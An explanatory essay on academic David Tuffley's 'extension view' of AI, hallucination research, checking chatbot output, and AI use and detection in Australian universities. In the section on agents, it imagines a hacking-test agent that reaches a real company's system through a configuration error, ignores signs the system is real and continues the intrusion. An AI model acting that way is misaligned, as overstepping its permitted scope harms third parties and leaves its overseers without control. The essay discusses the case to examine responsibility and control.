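# David Tuffley on ChatGPT and generative AI after 2022

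## Tuffley's view of AI before ChatGPT

David Tuffley is a senior lecturer in applied ethics and cybersecurity at Griffith University in Queensland, Australia, and writes about technology for The Conversation, a website where academics address general readers. He came to ethics from computing, having spent the first half of his career in IT at large organisations in Australia and the United Kingdom. He has a doctorate in software engineering, a master's degree in information systems, and a first degree in psychology, English literature and anthropology. According to the biography in his textbook *Beyond Coding* (2025), his work on technology, jobs and society has a readership of more than 2.75 million, and he has written over a hundred non-fiction books. His engineering background is relevant here because he mostly draws on software engineering methods to explain why the risks of AI are manageable.

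Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a request. Generative AI chatbots run on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Australian Book Review's *A tale of two species* describes the training as a search for patterns in how words and phrases relate to one another. To answer a question, the model estimates how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This basic process doesn't check whether sentences are true, so a model can produce a hallucination, a false or invented statement presented as fact.

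OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made generative AI famous, in late November 2022. Anyone had been able to use GPT-3, the language model behind it, for a small charge since June 2020. Griffith University's *Conversation starters and points of orientation* attributes the difference to ChatGPT being free and conversational. Once teachers noticed that it could write a credible undergraduate essay, many wanted to ban it.

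Tuffley wrote about a brain implant in The Conversation in late May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. Tuffley (2023), in *The FDA finally approved Elon Musk's Neuralink chip for human trials*, reviewed the worries that had held up approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, including that a surgical robot might damage tissue when inserting or removing the device, that the battery might overheat, and that the wires might drift through the brain. He mentions AI only in the closing lines, where he sees "clear parallels" with Neuralink and a growing need for regulation. He writes that neither technology should reach the public until exhaustive testing has proved it safe. This is a general standard for releasing AI, and the article does not assess chatbots or mention ChatGPT, which the public already had. Tuffley is also not among the ten Griffith University academics who gave short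 responses in the university's early collection *Let's chat about ChatGPT*.

### The extension view

Tuffley (2019) had set out his reasoning at much greater length three and a half years before ChatGPT, in *Human Intelligence + Artificial Intelligence = Human Potential*, published in the *Griffith Journal of Law & Human Dignity*. He had in mind the AI of that time: phone assistants such as Siri and Alexa, software that sorts documents for law firms, autopilots, and diagnostic systems. None of these would write a student's essay on request, so any view of chatbots drawn from the paper is an inference, not Tuffley's response to them.

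Tuffley's argument starts from the claim that AI is a tool whose value depends on what people do with it. He thinks popular culture wrongly presents AI as an outside threat, and he spends several pages on science fiction from H. G. Wells to *Black Mirror* to show how old this habit is. His own account begins with the smartphone. He writes that someone who looks at a phone a hundred times a day is already "a functional cyborg", even without an implant, because their mind extends into the device.

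Here he cites the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that things outside the skull can be part of a person's mind. Their best-known example is a man with a failing memory who keeps in a notebook what other people keep in their heads. They count the notebook as part of his mind partly because he relies on its contents without questioning them. That reasoning applies fairly well to a phone's contact list but poorly to a chatbot, whose answers a careful user has to question.

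After discussing the extended mind, Tuffley compares AI to vehicles. In the time a person walks eight kilometres, a car might cover 800 and a plane 8,000, but the driver is still responsible for what the car does, and the pilot for what the plane does. He suggests that the laws that bind an unaided person could "arguably" also bind the same person using AI, because the AI is an extension of that person and not something independent. His position, that AI extends human intelligence and people are responsible for its use, can be called the "extension view", though the term is not Tuffley's.

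His main example of the partnership is medical. Doctors in Japan had misdiagnosed a woman who had a rare form of leukaemia. A diagnostic AI compared her genome with more than 20 million cancer studies and, in under 20 minutes, found the right diagnosis and a treatment that proved correct. Tuffley credits the combination of doctors and AI, but in his account the correct diagnosis came from the AI alone. The case is good evidence that AI can be worth consulting. It is weaker evidence for the extension view, because the AI provided the answer rather than helping the doctors carry out a decision they had already made.

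Some of Tuffley's own material also makes the claim of neutrality harder to defend. Later in the paper he endorses design principles, including that developers should identify a community's norms and build them into the system. If developers can build values into a system, it has values before anyone uses it. *The ethical technologist*, an undated Griffith University article that closes with Tuffley's biography, goes further and describes the least desirable technology as the kind that dehumanises people through poor design. A more defensible version of his claim would be that whether a technology is good or bad always depends partly on how people use it. One chatbot could then still be worse than another before anyone uses either.

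The vehicle comparison has a similar gap. It supports the claim that some human or company is responsible for the harm, but not that the user always is. A driver is responsible for the steering, but a manufacturer may be responsible for faulty brakes. Governments also wrote many laws for cars that pedestrians never needed, covering licences, registration and compulsory insurance. Tuffley partly allows for this. He wants the law to forbid programming an AI to do harm, whether through negligence or by design, with a possible exception for narrowly constrained military uses. He doesn't say how to divide the blame when a reasonably careful developer and a reasonably careful user together injure somebody.

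Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter also has less control than a driver, who chooses every turn, because the model chooses the words. The comparison still holds as long as the person reads the letter before sending it, but it is weaker when the software is an agent that acts on its own.

Tuffley finds it "questionable" that an AI could be malicious independently of its human programming, because people write the code that determines how it behaves. He allows that people could instruct an AI to write its own code, but says that letting it develop malicious tendencies that way would be an act of unbelievable folly. His doubt is easiest to defend for conventional software, which follows rules and instructions that people wrote. Engineers write the training procedure for a large language model, but the model's behaviour comes out of the training and includes behaviour that nobody specified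 or wanted. The model can still be called a human product, but that no longer implies that people put a particular behaviour into it. One of Tuffley's own examples also shows that malice may be the wrong thing to look for.

### Managing the risks

That example is a furniture factory whose owners tell an AI to make furniture as efficiently as possible. The AI finds that robots are more efficient than people and removes the workers, then applies the same reasoning to everyone else, until the planet is one large furniture factory with no humans on it. The AI doesn't need to hate anyone to do this. Tuffley uses the example to illustrate the risk of an AI taking instructions too literally, one of his three areas of risk. The others are programming errors and cyber-attacks.

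He does not think the factory story should be taken literally either, because the people who set up such a plant would have to be both highly intelligent and wilfully ignorant of the obvious problem. He prefers the example of a hospital with an expert AI in charge of intensive care. He thinks the hospital would be unlikely to let the AI make life-and-death decisions without medical staff, given lawsuits and the 24-hour news cycle. This is a sensible argument about hospitals, but it depends on incentives, so it holds only where somebody would notice the harm, trace it to the AI and be able to sue.

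Tuffley trusts his own discipline, software engineering, to deal with programming errors. He argues that it is mature enough to guarantee quality, as civil engineers can guarantee that a bridge will stand, provided that people follow the defined process. He points to the software that flies airliners. The comparison works where engineers can specify correct behaviour in advance, such as the load a bridge must carry or the height an autopilot must hold. Nobody can write such a specification for every request the public might type into a chatbot.

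Tuffley recommends several defences against cyber-attacks, including blockchain, which keeps the same record on many separate computers. He says an attacker would have to change every copy before the next update, which he calls impossible in the time available. On many blockchains, however, control of a majority of the network can be enough. Even a perfect blockchain only protects records from tampering, so a system could still give bad answers from untampered data. Tuffley discusses data accuracy separately and briefly. He says algorithms can find trends in very large data sets and predict from them "with some degree of accuracy", and that combining methods can make the predictions reliable enough to use. This remark is about forecasting and does not cover software that makes up references.

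Tuffley bases these answers on a general argument about risk and benefit. Fire can burn down a village, but people kept it for cooked food, warmth and protection from predators. Nuclear technology led to the bombing of Hiroshima and also to cheap electricity. If a technology saves a million lives for every one it takes, Tuffley says, we should reduce the risk, and a ban would be unreasonable. He adds that humanity has so far managed not to destroy itself, even with an increasingly lethal arsenal. This last argument is weak, because only a species that had survived could make it, and surviving older dangers is little evidence that we will survive a new one. The argument about risk and benefit is much better, but it depends on knowing the ratio of benefit to harm, and he offers no estimate of that for AI.

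Tuffley says that the warnings of Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking must be taken seriously, although he thinks Musk may have spoken of "summoning the demon" to frighten the public and so push governments towards regulation. He also argues that some catastrophe will eventually threaten humans with extinction, and that technology, particularly AI, is the best chance of preventing it, provided that AI helpers stay in a supportive role, with humans "always in overall control".

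In 2019, Tuffley thought that manageable risks should not unreasonably restrain AI's development. In the 2023 Neuralink article, he applied a stricter standard and wanted proof of safety before release. The two views are compatible, since a company can develop a system for years without releasing it, and he had always wanted careful engineering. But the later standard puts more of the burden of proof on those releasing AI.

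Tuffley wants developers to follow design principles set by consensus rather than decree, and he looks to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body with about 420,000 members in 160 countries. He summarises eight headings from its work on ethical AI, including human rights, embedded values, personal data, autonomous weapons and the law. Some are much more demanding than others. The heading on values describes a procedure in which developers find out a community's norms, implement them, then check that they fit. The one on economics calls only for "careful attention" to technologies that reduce the need for human intervention, which a developer could agree to without changing anything.

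### The three-question test

For individuals and developers alike Tuffley offers something shorter, which he adapts from the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant. Before using a technology in some way, a person should consider three questions:

1. Would it be acceptable if everyone did it?
2. Will it harm, diminish or dehumanise anyone, including strangers?
3. Have the people it affects given informed consent?

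The question about everyone comes from Kant's demand that people act only on principles they could will as universal law. The questions about harm and consent are closer to his rule against treating a person merely as a means. Tuffley's versions are looser than Kant's, and he says he wants them simple enough to work online and offline.

Tuffley had been using these rules for years. In *Three golden rules for ethical cyber citizenship*, apparently from late 2013, he put forward nearly the same three rules after a case at the Australian Defence Force Academy, in which two cadets used Skype to transmit images of a sex act without the woman's knowledge or consent. The test gives a quick and clear answer in that case because one person does something to another with a device, and the harm and lack of consent are plain.

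In both places, though, the rule for scoring the answers contains a slip. Tuffley writes that if the answer to any of the questions is "no", the use is arguably unethical. That works for universality and consent, but it is backwards for harm, where "no" means the use will not harm anyone. Taken literally, the rule makes every harmless use of technology arguably unethical, and it allows a harmful one if everyone could do it and the victims agreed. He clearly means that an acceptable use gets a yes for universality, a no for harm and a yes for consent. When he repeats the questions later in the 2019 paper, in the part for developers, he leaves out the scoring rule. The two-part version in Griffith University's *The ethical technologist* also avoids the slip, by requiring informed consent and no harm to the user, but it leaves out harm to other people, which the longer test covers.

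The repair leaves a deeper conflict between Kant's ethics and the cost-benefit calculation, and the paper has no rule for choosing between them. Cars harm people, including people who never agreed to the risk, and so do some of the medical technologies that Tuffley defends. A strict reading of the harm question would rule these technologies out, but his argument about a million lives saved for each one lost would keep them. The most workable reading is probably that the three questions apply to a particular person's use of a technology, while the weighing of lives applies to society's decision to allow the technology at all.

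The following example, which is not Tuffley's, applies the repaired test to a chatbot. A manager who has to write performance reviews for a team pastes the staff records, including sick leave and old complaints, into a public chatbot and asks for a summary of each person.

If every manager did this, a few technology companies would hold the private employment histories of much of the workforce, and staff would have good reason to stop telling their employers about an illness. Few people would find that acceptable. Harm is less certain, but the manager cannot rule it out. Griffith University noted that early ChatGPT displayed a notice warning users that the company's AI trainers might review their conversations, so a stranger could read about an employee's illness. The summary might also contain an error that is repeated in somebody's review. The clearest failure is consent, because the staff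 gave their details to an employer for payroll and leave, and nobody asked them about this use. The rule that protects only the user would miss most of the problem, since the user is the manager and the people at risk are the staff.

On the extension view, the manager is responsible for all of it, and "the chatbot wrote it" is no defence. If the manager instead explained the plan to the team, got their freely given consent, and used a system that keeps the records inside the organisation, the answers could be yes, no and yes, although the manager would still fail Tuffley's rule as written because of the "no". Deleting the names and carrying on as before would be a poorer fix, because in a team of six, a job title and the dates of someone's sick leave are usually enough to identify them.

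## What generative AI can do and when to trust it

A manager who gets the team's consent and keeps the records private still has to decide whether to believe the chatbot's summaries. It is unclear what Tuffley would advise. His 2023 article on Neuralink doesn't discuss chatbots' accuracy, and his relevant claims date from 2019, when he argued that sound engineering can guarantee software quality, that AI would need "decades" to replace humans in all their complexity, and that an AI is an extension of the person using it.

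### Why fluent answers can be false

A language model learns what text usually looks like, and false text can look exactly like true text. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, compared early ChatGPT to a phone's autocomplete, except that people also gave feedback to refine its topics, language and tone. If somebody asks for a reference to a journal article on a narrow subject, the model can predict a surname, then a year, then a title with the right technical words, because its training text contained a huge number of references. Each part is likely given the parts before it, but nothing in the process requires the whole reference to match a real article.

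Early users found the invented references very persuasive. In UTS's *A ‘hallucinating’ research assistant?*, the writer recalls thinking they had "hit the jackpot" with a set of them, because the authors were real academics and the titles had the right scientific tone. The same article retells how the chatbot made up a Guardian article so plausible that its supposed author wondered if they had written it and forgotten. A student reading such a reference is even less likely to notice that it is invented, so the only useful check is to look for the article.

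Some errors have simpler causes. The University of Edinburgh's *AI accuracy* points out that the training data may be wrong or out of date, and that developers may have set up a system to answer even when it doesn't find the information. Better data would help with the first problem but would not eliminate hallucination.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an OpenAI paper by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025), explains why. It compares writing true statements with the easier job of sorting valid statements from invalid ones, and proves that a model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn a famous person's birthday from thousands of repetitions, but a birthday that appears only once in the training text is hard to tell from any other date. If a fifth of the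 birthdays in the training text appear only once, the result implies that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training.

That result assumes the model gives an answer. It could say "I don't know" instead, and the second half of the paper is about why models often don't. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing raises a model's average score whenever it has any chance of being right. With a 10% chance, for example, a guess adds 0.1 points on average. Developers who choose models by these scores, or train models to raise them, will end up with models that guess.

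The paper's remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose the test's instructions call for an answer only when the model is more than 75% sure. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong one loses three. At 50% confidence, a guess loses a point on average (0.5 minus 1.5), while at 90% it gains 0.6 (0.9 minus 0.3). A guess breaks even at exactly 75%. For any threshold *t*, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) puts the break-even point at *t*.

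Models are usually scored by how many questions they answer correctly, which can hide how often they are wrong. OpenAI published a comparison of two of its 2025 models on deliberately hard factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost all of them and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, a small version of GPT-5, declined to answer about half and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Ranked by right answers alone, o4-mini would come first, though it made nearly three times as many errors. These error rates are not typical of everyday questions, which are much easier.

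This is a problem for Tuffley's confidence in engineering. Developers could follow their process perfectly and still get a model that presents guesses as facts, because the process measured the wrong thing. But people chose the scoring and can change it, which fits his view that the faults of AI are human faults.

### How often the tools are wrong

*New sources of inaccuracy*, an August 2025 article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, reports that even the best generative AI tools produce some false information however people use them, and that the rate varies a great deal by topic. In one test of ChatGPT on scientific questions with a broad, established consensus, 0.6% of the academic references were made up, far fewer than in earlier studies. At that rate, a list of 50 references would have about a one in four chance of containing at least one fake. The 0.6% doesn't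 include real references that fail to support the claims attached to them.

The same article mentions that OpenAI's Whisper, a speech-to-text system, made up misleading content in transcripts of medical conversations. Whisper also generates likely text, so it can add words that nobody said when a recording has a pause or a mumble. Most people would see little reason to check a transcript because they think of transcription as copying.

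Medicine also has some of the most striking results from 2026, both good and bad. The Medical Republic's *AI probably not ready for wider deployment in healthcare* covers a US study in which a model outperformed physicians across the experiments, including on unedited records from an emergency department. That is much stronger evidence for medical AI than the single leukaemia case Tuffley relied on in 2019. But Australian researchers commenting on the study also cited a test in which ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for health questions, rated more than half of the emergency scenarios as less urgent than they were.

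These results are compatible because they concern different systems and different tasks. The researchers argue that a system can be accurate on the task it was tested on and still respond to requests it wasn't designed to handle. ChatGPT Health was not designed to decide how urgently a patient needs care, but it answers when people ask. A person with chest pain who has read that AI beats doctors at diagnosis could reasonably, and dangerously, conclude that the app on their phone does too.

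The same commentary sees real opportunities for AI to support doctors in busy settings, according to Flinders University's *Medical AI moving faster than safety checks* (2026), but questions whether skill at text-based cases is enough. Open Forum's *Handle with care* reports its argument that clinical work also depends on examining patients, listening to them, understanding their circumstances and taking responsibility for the outcome, and that current AI can't safely do these things on its own. Tuffley similarly described a hospital in 2019 that keeps its staff in charge for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Those pressures do little to protect someone who asks an app at home and never gets to the hospital.

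Griffith University's *The ethical technologist* sets a more useful standard for that person by requiring that people learn the consequences of using a technology before they consent to it. A general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes hardly meets this standard, because someone deciding whether to call an ambulance would need to know how often the tool misses emergencies.

### What to check

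Suppose a chatbot writes a one-page briefing that contains 20 factual claims, and each claim has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about one briefing in three will contain an error. For a 95% chance of an error-free briefing, each claim would need about a 99.7% chance of being right.

Real errors often depend on one another. If the model confuses two people with the same name, everything it then writes about that person may be wrong. The average is still 0.4 errors per briefing, but the errors bunch together. At the extreme, where all 20 claims are either right or wrong together, 98% of briefings would be entirely correct and the other 2% entirely wrong. A reader who finds one error should therefore be more suspicious of the rest of the page.

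Few people will check all 20 claims, and they don't need to. If a reader's decision depends on five of them, there is about a 90% chance that all five are right without checking, so roughly one decision in ten would rest on a mistake. Checking those five carefully removes most of that risk, even though it raises the chance of an error-free page only from 67% to 74%. As a rough rule, a check is worth making when the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do is greater than the effort of checking. With a 2% chance of error, a two-minute check is worthwhile if the mistake would take more than 100 minutes to put right. A wrong date in a private note probably wouldn't take that long, but a false complaint in an employee's review would take far longer.

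The check has to use something other than the chatbot. For a reference, this means opening the source and reading the passage; for a calculation, redoing it or trying the formula on numbers with a known answer. Asking the same model if it is sure is a poor substitute. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models graded their own summaries above others that human judges considered equally good. A second chatbot is somewhat better, but it may have learned the same error from the same websites.

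Checking claims one at a time also misses whatever the model left out. A summary of an employee's file could be accurate in every sentence but omit that a colleague withdrew a complaint, and only someone who knows the file would notice.

Deakin University's *Spotting AI 'hallucinations'* (2026), a guide for students and researchers, says generative AI is good at tasks such as summarising readings, brainstorming and explaining complex ideas in plain language. Brainstorming is the safest of these, since a bad idea does little harm and the user judges each one anyway. Summaries are riskier because they can leave things out, although the user can check the original. Explanations can be the riskiest, because the people who most need them are the least able to spot errors.

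None of these rules is Tuffley's. His advice to individuals in 2019 was the three-question test for whether a use of technology is fair to other people. The test doesn't cover whether an AI's answer is true, so a manager could pass it and still put a hallucination in somebody's review.

### The forecast of decades

Tuffley's 2019 forecast is hard to test because "in all their complexity" is such a high standard. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has a useful measure of how fast the tools have improved. A model's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR reported that the best model it tested had a horizon of about an hour on mostly software-related tasks, and that the horizon of leading models had doubled about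 every seven months since 2019.

At that pace, leading models would need 11 more doublings to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours, which would happen around 2031. That is only 12 years after Tuffley wrote, much sooner than "decades", although long software tasks are only a small part of what humans do.

A time horizon is a poor guide to trust, however, because it describes tasks on which the model fails half the time. Suppose, as a simplification, that the risk of failure is the same for every hour of work. A model with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task would then have a 98% chance only on tasks of less than two minutes. The tasks a user can rely on a model to do are much shorter than those it can sometimes do, although both get longer as the horizon grows.

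METR's tasks also differ from much office work, because most of them involve software and a computer can score the results. An office choosing between chatbots would learn more by testing each one on last month's work, where it already knows what a good answer looks like, than by comparing published scores.

The forecast has not failed. AI in late 2026 does not replace humans in all their complexity, and the commentary on medical AI lists several parts of a doctor's work that AI can't safely do alone. But the forecast is much less reassuring than it seemed in 2019. An employer can cut a job once software does enough of the work to an acceptable standard, even if it can't match a whole person, and that could happen long before the "decades" are up.

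### When the tool acts on its own

Checking an answer before using it works for a chatbot that only produces text, but an agent, a system that carries out a series of actions by itself, may do damage before anyone checks its work. Agents are therefore a hard case for the extension view. Suppose a company tests how well an agent can break into computers. The testers tell the agent that it is in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. It enters another company's real system, disregards signs that the system is real and continues its task without trying to hide anything.

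No person chose the other company as a target, so the agent is hard to call an extension of human will, just as a driver would not call a car that left the road and went into a stranger's house an extension of theirs. The incident also undermines Tuffley's condition that humans stay "always in overall control", because the testers wrongly believed they were in control.

The obvious reply is that people trained the model, set the task, gave it false information about where it was and made the configuration error. A human security tester given the same information might have made the same mistake, at least at first. The model acted recklessly but did not conceal what it did. That fits Tuffley's factory story, in which an AI does harm by following its instructions too literally, better than it fits the idea of a malicious machine.

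This reply works for responsibility but not for control. A tribunal in British Columbia took a similar view of responsibility in 2024, in a case that *New sources of inaccuracy* lists among the consequences of hallucination. Air Canada's chatbot had misled a passenger about claiming a bereavement discount, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline pay. Since the passenger was using the chatbot, the case also shows that someone other than the user can be responsible for an AI.

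Griffith University's article distinguishes three levels of ethics: those of the individual technologist, the organisation, and the wider system of laws and accepted conduct. Tuffley's driver belongs to the personal level. The failure in the imagined security test is mainly organisational, because somebody should have confirmed that the test network was closed before running the agent on it.

An individual using an agent can take the equivalent precaution by deciding beforehand what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that sorts email doesn't need permission to delete or send messages. One that books travel can wait for approval before it pays. The user can still check the result afterwards, but that only limits damage that has already happened.

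## Learning, cheating and assessment at university

Universities have their own reason to limit the use of generative AI. An employer who needs a report may not care who or what wrote it, as long as it is right. But a lecturer usually sets an essay so that the student will learn something by writing it, and even a flawless answer from a chatbot can defeat that purpose.

### The skills Tuffley wants graduates to have

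Tuffley's textbook *Beyond Coding* came out in October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT. Griffith University's *New open access textbook* describes it as a text for Professional ICT Practice, a course at the university. In the introduction, Tuffley complains that IT students often graduate with impressive technical skills but struggle in their first jobs because they can't explain their code to a confused manager or they freeze when a project goes wrong.

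Tuffley mentions AI by name only once in the introduction and the chapters on communication, teamwork, ethics and client relations. In the ethics chapter, *Professional Ethics & Responsibility*, he lists it with big data, facial recognition and social media algorithms as tools that can solve amazing problems but also cause tremendous harm. That is close to what he wrote in 2019. He takes no position in these chapters on whether students may use ChatGPT.

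A chatbot can take over some of the skills Tuffley teaches more easily than others. One exercise in *Communication Skills for IT Professionals* is to rewrite a stiff sentence about a firewall installation in plain English, which a chatbot can do in seconds. An example in *Customer Service & Client Relations* is harder to hand over. A client asks for a faster website, but the underlying problem is that customers are abandoning slow pages and sales are falling. Tuffley wants students to keep asking why until they find the cause. A chatbot can ask why too, but somebody has to realise that the client's request may be the wrong place to start.

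In the ethics chapter, Tuffley also returns to a conflict he left open in 2019, between weighing total benefits and following Kant's rules. He now teaches both approaches and applies each to facial recognition in public places. He still gives no rule for choosing between them, and tells students to aim for a well-reasoned decision they can defend.

His advice on attribution is the closest these chapters come to discussing cheating. He tells developers to acknowledge other people's code, designs and ideas, and to use only code that they wrote or that is properly licensed. This advice is hard to apply to code from a chatbot, since the student didn't write it and there may be no person to credit. Academic integrity, meaning honesty about whose work a student submits and how they made it, covers this case better.

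Secretly submitting a chatbot's essays also clearly fails Tuffley's three-question test from 2019, although this application of the test is not his. If every student did it, employers could learn nothing about anyone's ability from marks. In the meantime, students who did their own work would lose out, and the marker agreed to assess a student, not a chatbot.

### How much students use AI

In July 2026, Turnitin, a US company whose plagiarism-checking software many universities use, released figures on Australian work. Jha (2026) reports in *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* that 53.6% of the tertiary submissions Turnitin processed between October 2025 and April 2026 used some form of AI, and that "10% of these submissions" were more than 80% AI-written.

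"These" is ambiguous, but it more likely refers to all submissions than to only those with some AI writing. In *The integrity panic is bigger than the problem*, Borek (2026), Turnitin's senior director for the Asia-Pacific region, writes of "1 in 10 submissions" with no such restriction, and compares that with 19.4% in the United States. This would mean that about 10% of all submissions were mostly AI-written and another 44% or so contained a smaller amount. If "these" refers only to submissions with some AI writing, mostly AI-written work makes up about 5.4% of the total.

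Neither figure is a share of students. One student can submit a dozen assignments in a year, so the 10% could come from a small group who used AI for everything or a large group who each used it once.

"Some AI" is also a very broad category, which according to Borek includes grammar checking and citation support. UNSW Sydney had noticed this kind of use three years earlier. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT forcing 'fruitful conversations' about assessment* (2023) reports that the university's new detection tool found no "huge spikes" in misconduct, but considerable use of AI to correct grammar and to translate students' own work into English. It also caught some students whose paid ghostwriters had used ChatGPT.

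Whether translation is cheating depends on what the course is meant to teach. A student who works out an argument in Mandarin and uses software to translate it into English has probably done what a history lecturer wanted. In a course on academic English, the same student has skipped the work of writing in English.

Ken Purnell, a professor at CQUniversity, argues that claims of widespread cheating are overstated and that degrees lose value when universities keep using outdated assessment (reported in Roberts, 2026, *AI cheating isn't breaking universities, but old-school assessment might*). Turnitin's figures can't settle how common cheating is, because they don't separate permitted from forbidden use. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, and Borek uses the figures to argue for AI tools that let teachers see how a student reached the final draft.

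### Why a detector's flag is weak evidence

An AI detector is software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. An early test of whether experienced markers could do this instead was discouraging. In *Investigating marker accuracy in differentiating between university scripts written by students*, Hassoulas, Powell and colleagues (2023) recruited 34 markers at a medical school in Wales. The markers read undergraduate reflections, postgraduate essays or both. Each set had two scripts by students and one by ChatGPT-3.5, and markers could label each script "student", "ChatGPT" or "don't know".

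Only 23% of markers identified the machine-written reflection, and 19% the machine-written essay. The paper also states that 59% wrongly attributed the undergraduates' own scripts to ChatGPT, but this is probably a mistake. For the ChatGPT reflection, 23% were right and 18% were unsure, which leaves exactly 59% who thought a student had written it. The study is therefore better evidence that markers miss machine-written text than that they accuse honest students.

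The study also used ChatGPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and each result depends on a single machine-written script. The markers' most useful clue was that they couldn't find some of the references, but newer systems invent fewer references.

Detection software has a different problem. Suppose 1,000 students each submit an essay, and AI wrote 100 of the essays. A detector catches 80 of those and wrongly flags 18 of the other 900.

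| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Student-written | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

The detector clears 98% of the honest students, but 18 of the 98 students it flags, nearly one in five, are innocent. There are nine honest essays for every machine-written one, so even a small error rate among the honest essays produces many false accusations. The share of accusations that are false rises as cheating becomes rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 essays were machine-written, the same detector would catch 16 and wrongly flag about 20, so most of the accused students would be innocent.

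The detector does much better at estimating the total. It flags 98 essays when the true number is 100, because the 20 it misses and the 18 it wrongly flags nearly cancel out. A figure like Turnitin's 10% could therefore be roughly right for a whole country even if the software were a poor basis for punishing individual students.

Honest students also risk a false flag with every essay. If the errors are independent, a 2% chance per essay gives a student who writes 24 essays over a degree a 38% chance of at least one false flag. But the errors may not be independent. If the detector reacts to something in a student's ordinary style, a few students will get most of the false flags, and their earlier flags will look like proof of cheating when they are the same mistake repeated.

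A correct flag doesn't prove misconduct either. As Jha points out, a high score may reflect AI use that the student disclosed. If 30 of the 80 correctly flagged students had permission to use AI and disclosed it, then 48 of the 98 flagged students did nothing wrong.

Borek suggests that a teacher should first compare flagged work with the student's usual style, then talk to the student, and that a student who still denies wrongdoing should have a genuine appeal. Comparing styles gives the teacher evidence that the Welsh markers, who read anonymous scripts, did not have, but it also casts suspicion on a student who has simply improved. The conversation is more useful, because a student who wrote the essay can usually explain why they dropped an argument or chose a particular source. In UNSW's *AI - The New Chapter in Higher Education*, a member of the teaching staff advises students to keep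 their drafts for the same reason. Drafts help but don't prove who wrote the essay, since a chatbot can write those too.

### Griffith University's assessment rules

Griffith University, where Tuffley teaches, is trying to depend less on detectors by changing the assessments. This is the university's policy and not a statement of Tuffley's views. Griffith University's *Clear, fair assessment in the age of artificial intelligence* sets one of three conditions for each assessment:

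- **Secure:** students must not use AI, and using it is academic misconduct.
- **Responsible use:** students have to work with AI, and the task assesses how well they do so, including the social, legal and ethical side.
- **Optional use:** students choose whether to use AI, but must meet the learning outcomes without relying on it too much.

In a responsible-use or optional-use task, failing to reference AI correctly is misconduct.

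The university calls the courses with secure assessments Gateway Courses. Every learning outcome of a degree must be securely assessed in at least one of them. They make up at least 25% of any degree and close to half for most undergraduates, which is at least six and typically nearly 12 courses in a degree of 24. Students might sit a supervised exam, work on a placement where a supervisor vouches for them, perform a laboratory task, write in software that records the writing process, or defend their written work in an unscripted oral assessment.

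With this approach, the university doesn't have to work out from a finished text who wrote it. A student who gets a chatbot to write every take-home essay will still have to show the same knowledge in a room without one. But some methods are more secure than others. Software that records typing can't easily distinguish composing a paragraph from copying it off a phone. An oral assessment is much harder to fake, but assessing 300 students for 15 minutes each would take 75 hours of staff time. And an exam can't test whether someone can spend a month on a difficult project, which is a large part of what many graduates will do.

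The optional-use condition gives students the weakest incentive to be honest, because disclosing heavy use of AI gives the marker grounds to decide that they relied on it too much, while hiding it may go undetected. Griffith could reduce this problem by giving examples of acceptable and excessive use for each task. Jha proposes that students document their use of AI throughout the unit and explain why they accepted or rejected its suggestions. That would reward judgement as well as the finished product, but a chatbot can also write a convincing account of this kind, so students would need to do some of the explaining in person.

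Griffith University is much more permissive about private study, where it tells students they can use AI without citing it, for instance to make practice questions or explain a complex idea in plain language. For editing, it suggests pasting in only short sections and asking for feedback instead of a rewrite. It reminds students that they are responsible for the quality and originality of what they submit. This division of responsibility is much the same as in Tuffley's extension view.

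### Tutor, partner or tool

Flenady and Sparrow (2025), in *Cut the bullshit*, think it is perverse to put that responsibility on students. They argue that a person who makes a claim takes on a duty to back it up with reasons if challenged. Some people ignore the duty, but others can still hold them to it. Nobody can hold a chatbot to that duty, so they conclude that it can't vouch for a claim, even if its output looks as though it does.

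They take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without concern for whether it is true. Such speech can still be true, and they accept that AI output may be mostly accurate, so reducing hallucinations would not answer their objection.

If a university calls this system a tutor, the student has to answer for its mistakes in a subject they have only begun to learn. One response is to teach students the standards of their discipline and have them judge the AI's output by those standards. Flenady and Sparrow reply that students learn to care about such standards from teachers who hold them to account and whom they can question in turn. If AI tutors and AI marking replace much of that contact, students will lose the motivation and skill needed to check AI. Flenady and Sparrow don't want a total ban, which they call neither possible nor desirable.

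Tuffley would accept their premise, since he too thinks that people, not machines, are responsible. The disagreement is about which people can take on that responsibility. The partnership he described in 2019 was between AI and doctors, who have years of training to help them judge a suggested diagnosis. A first-year student has no such training. His comparison with drivers also overlooks inexperience, because a learner has an experienced driver in the next seat.

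Tuffley's later account of teamwork also suggests that "partnership" is the wrong word. In *Teamwork & Collaboration*, he describes a team building a mobile banking app whose security specialist kept raising concerns about encryption. The others wanted to ignore her until a competitor's similar app suffered a major data breach. Tuffley values colleagues who explain their thinking and disagree when they have reason to. A chatbot can list security risks when asked, but it has no professional reputation at stake and won't have to face the customers if their data leaks. Tuffley doesn't make this comparison himself, since the chapter doesn't discuss AI.

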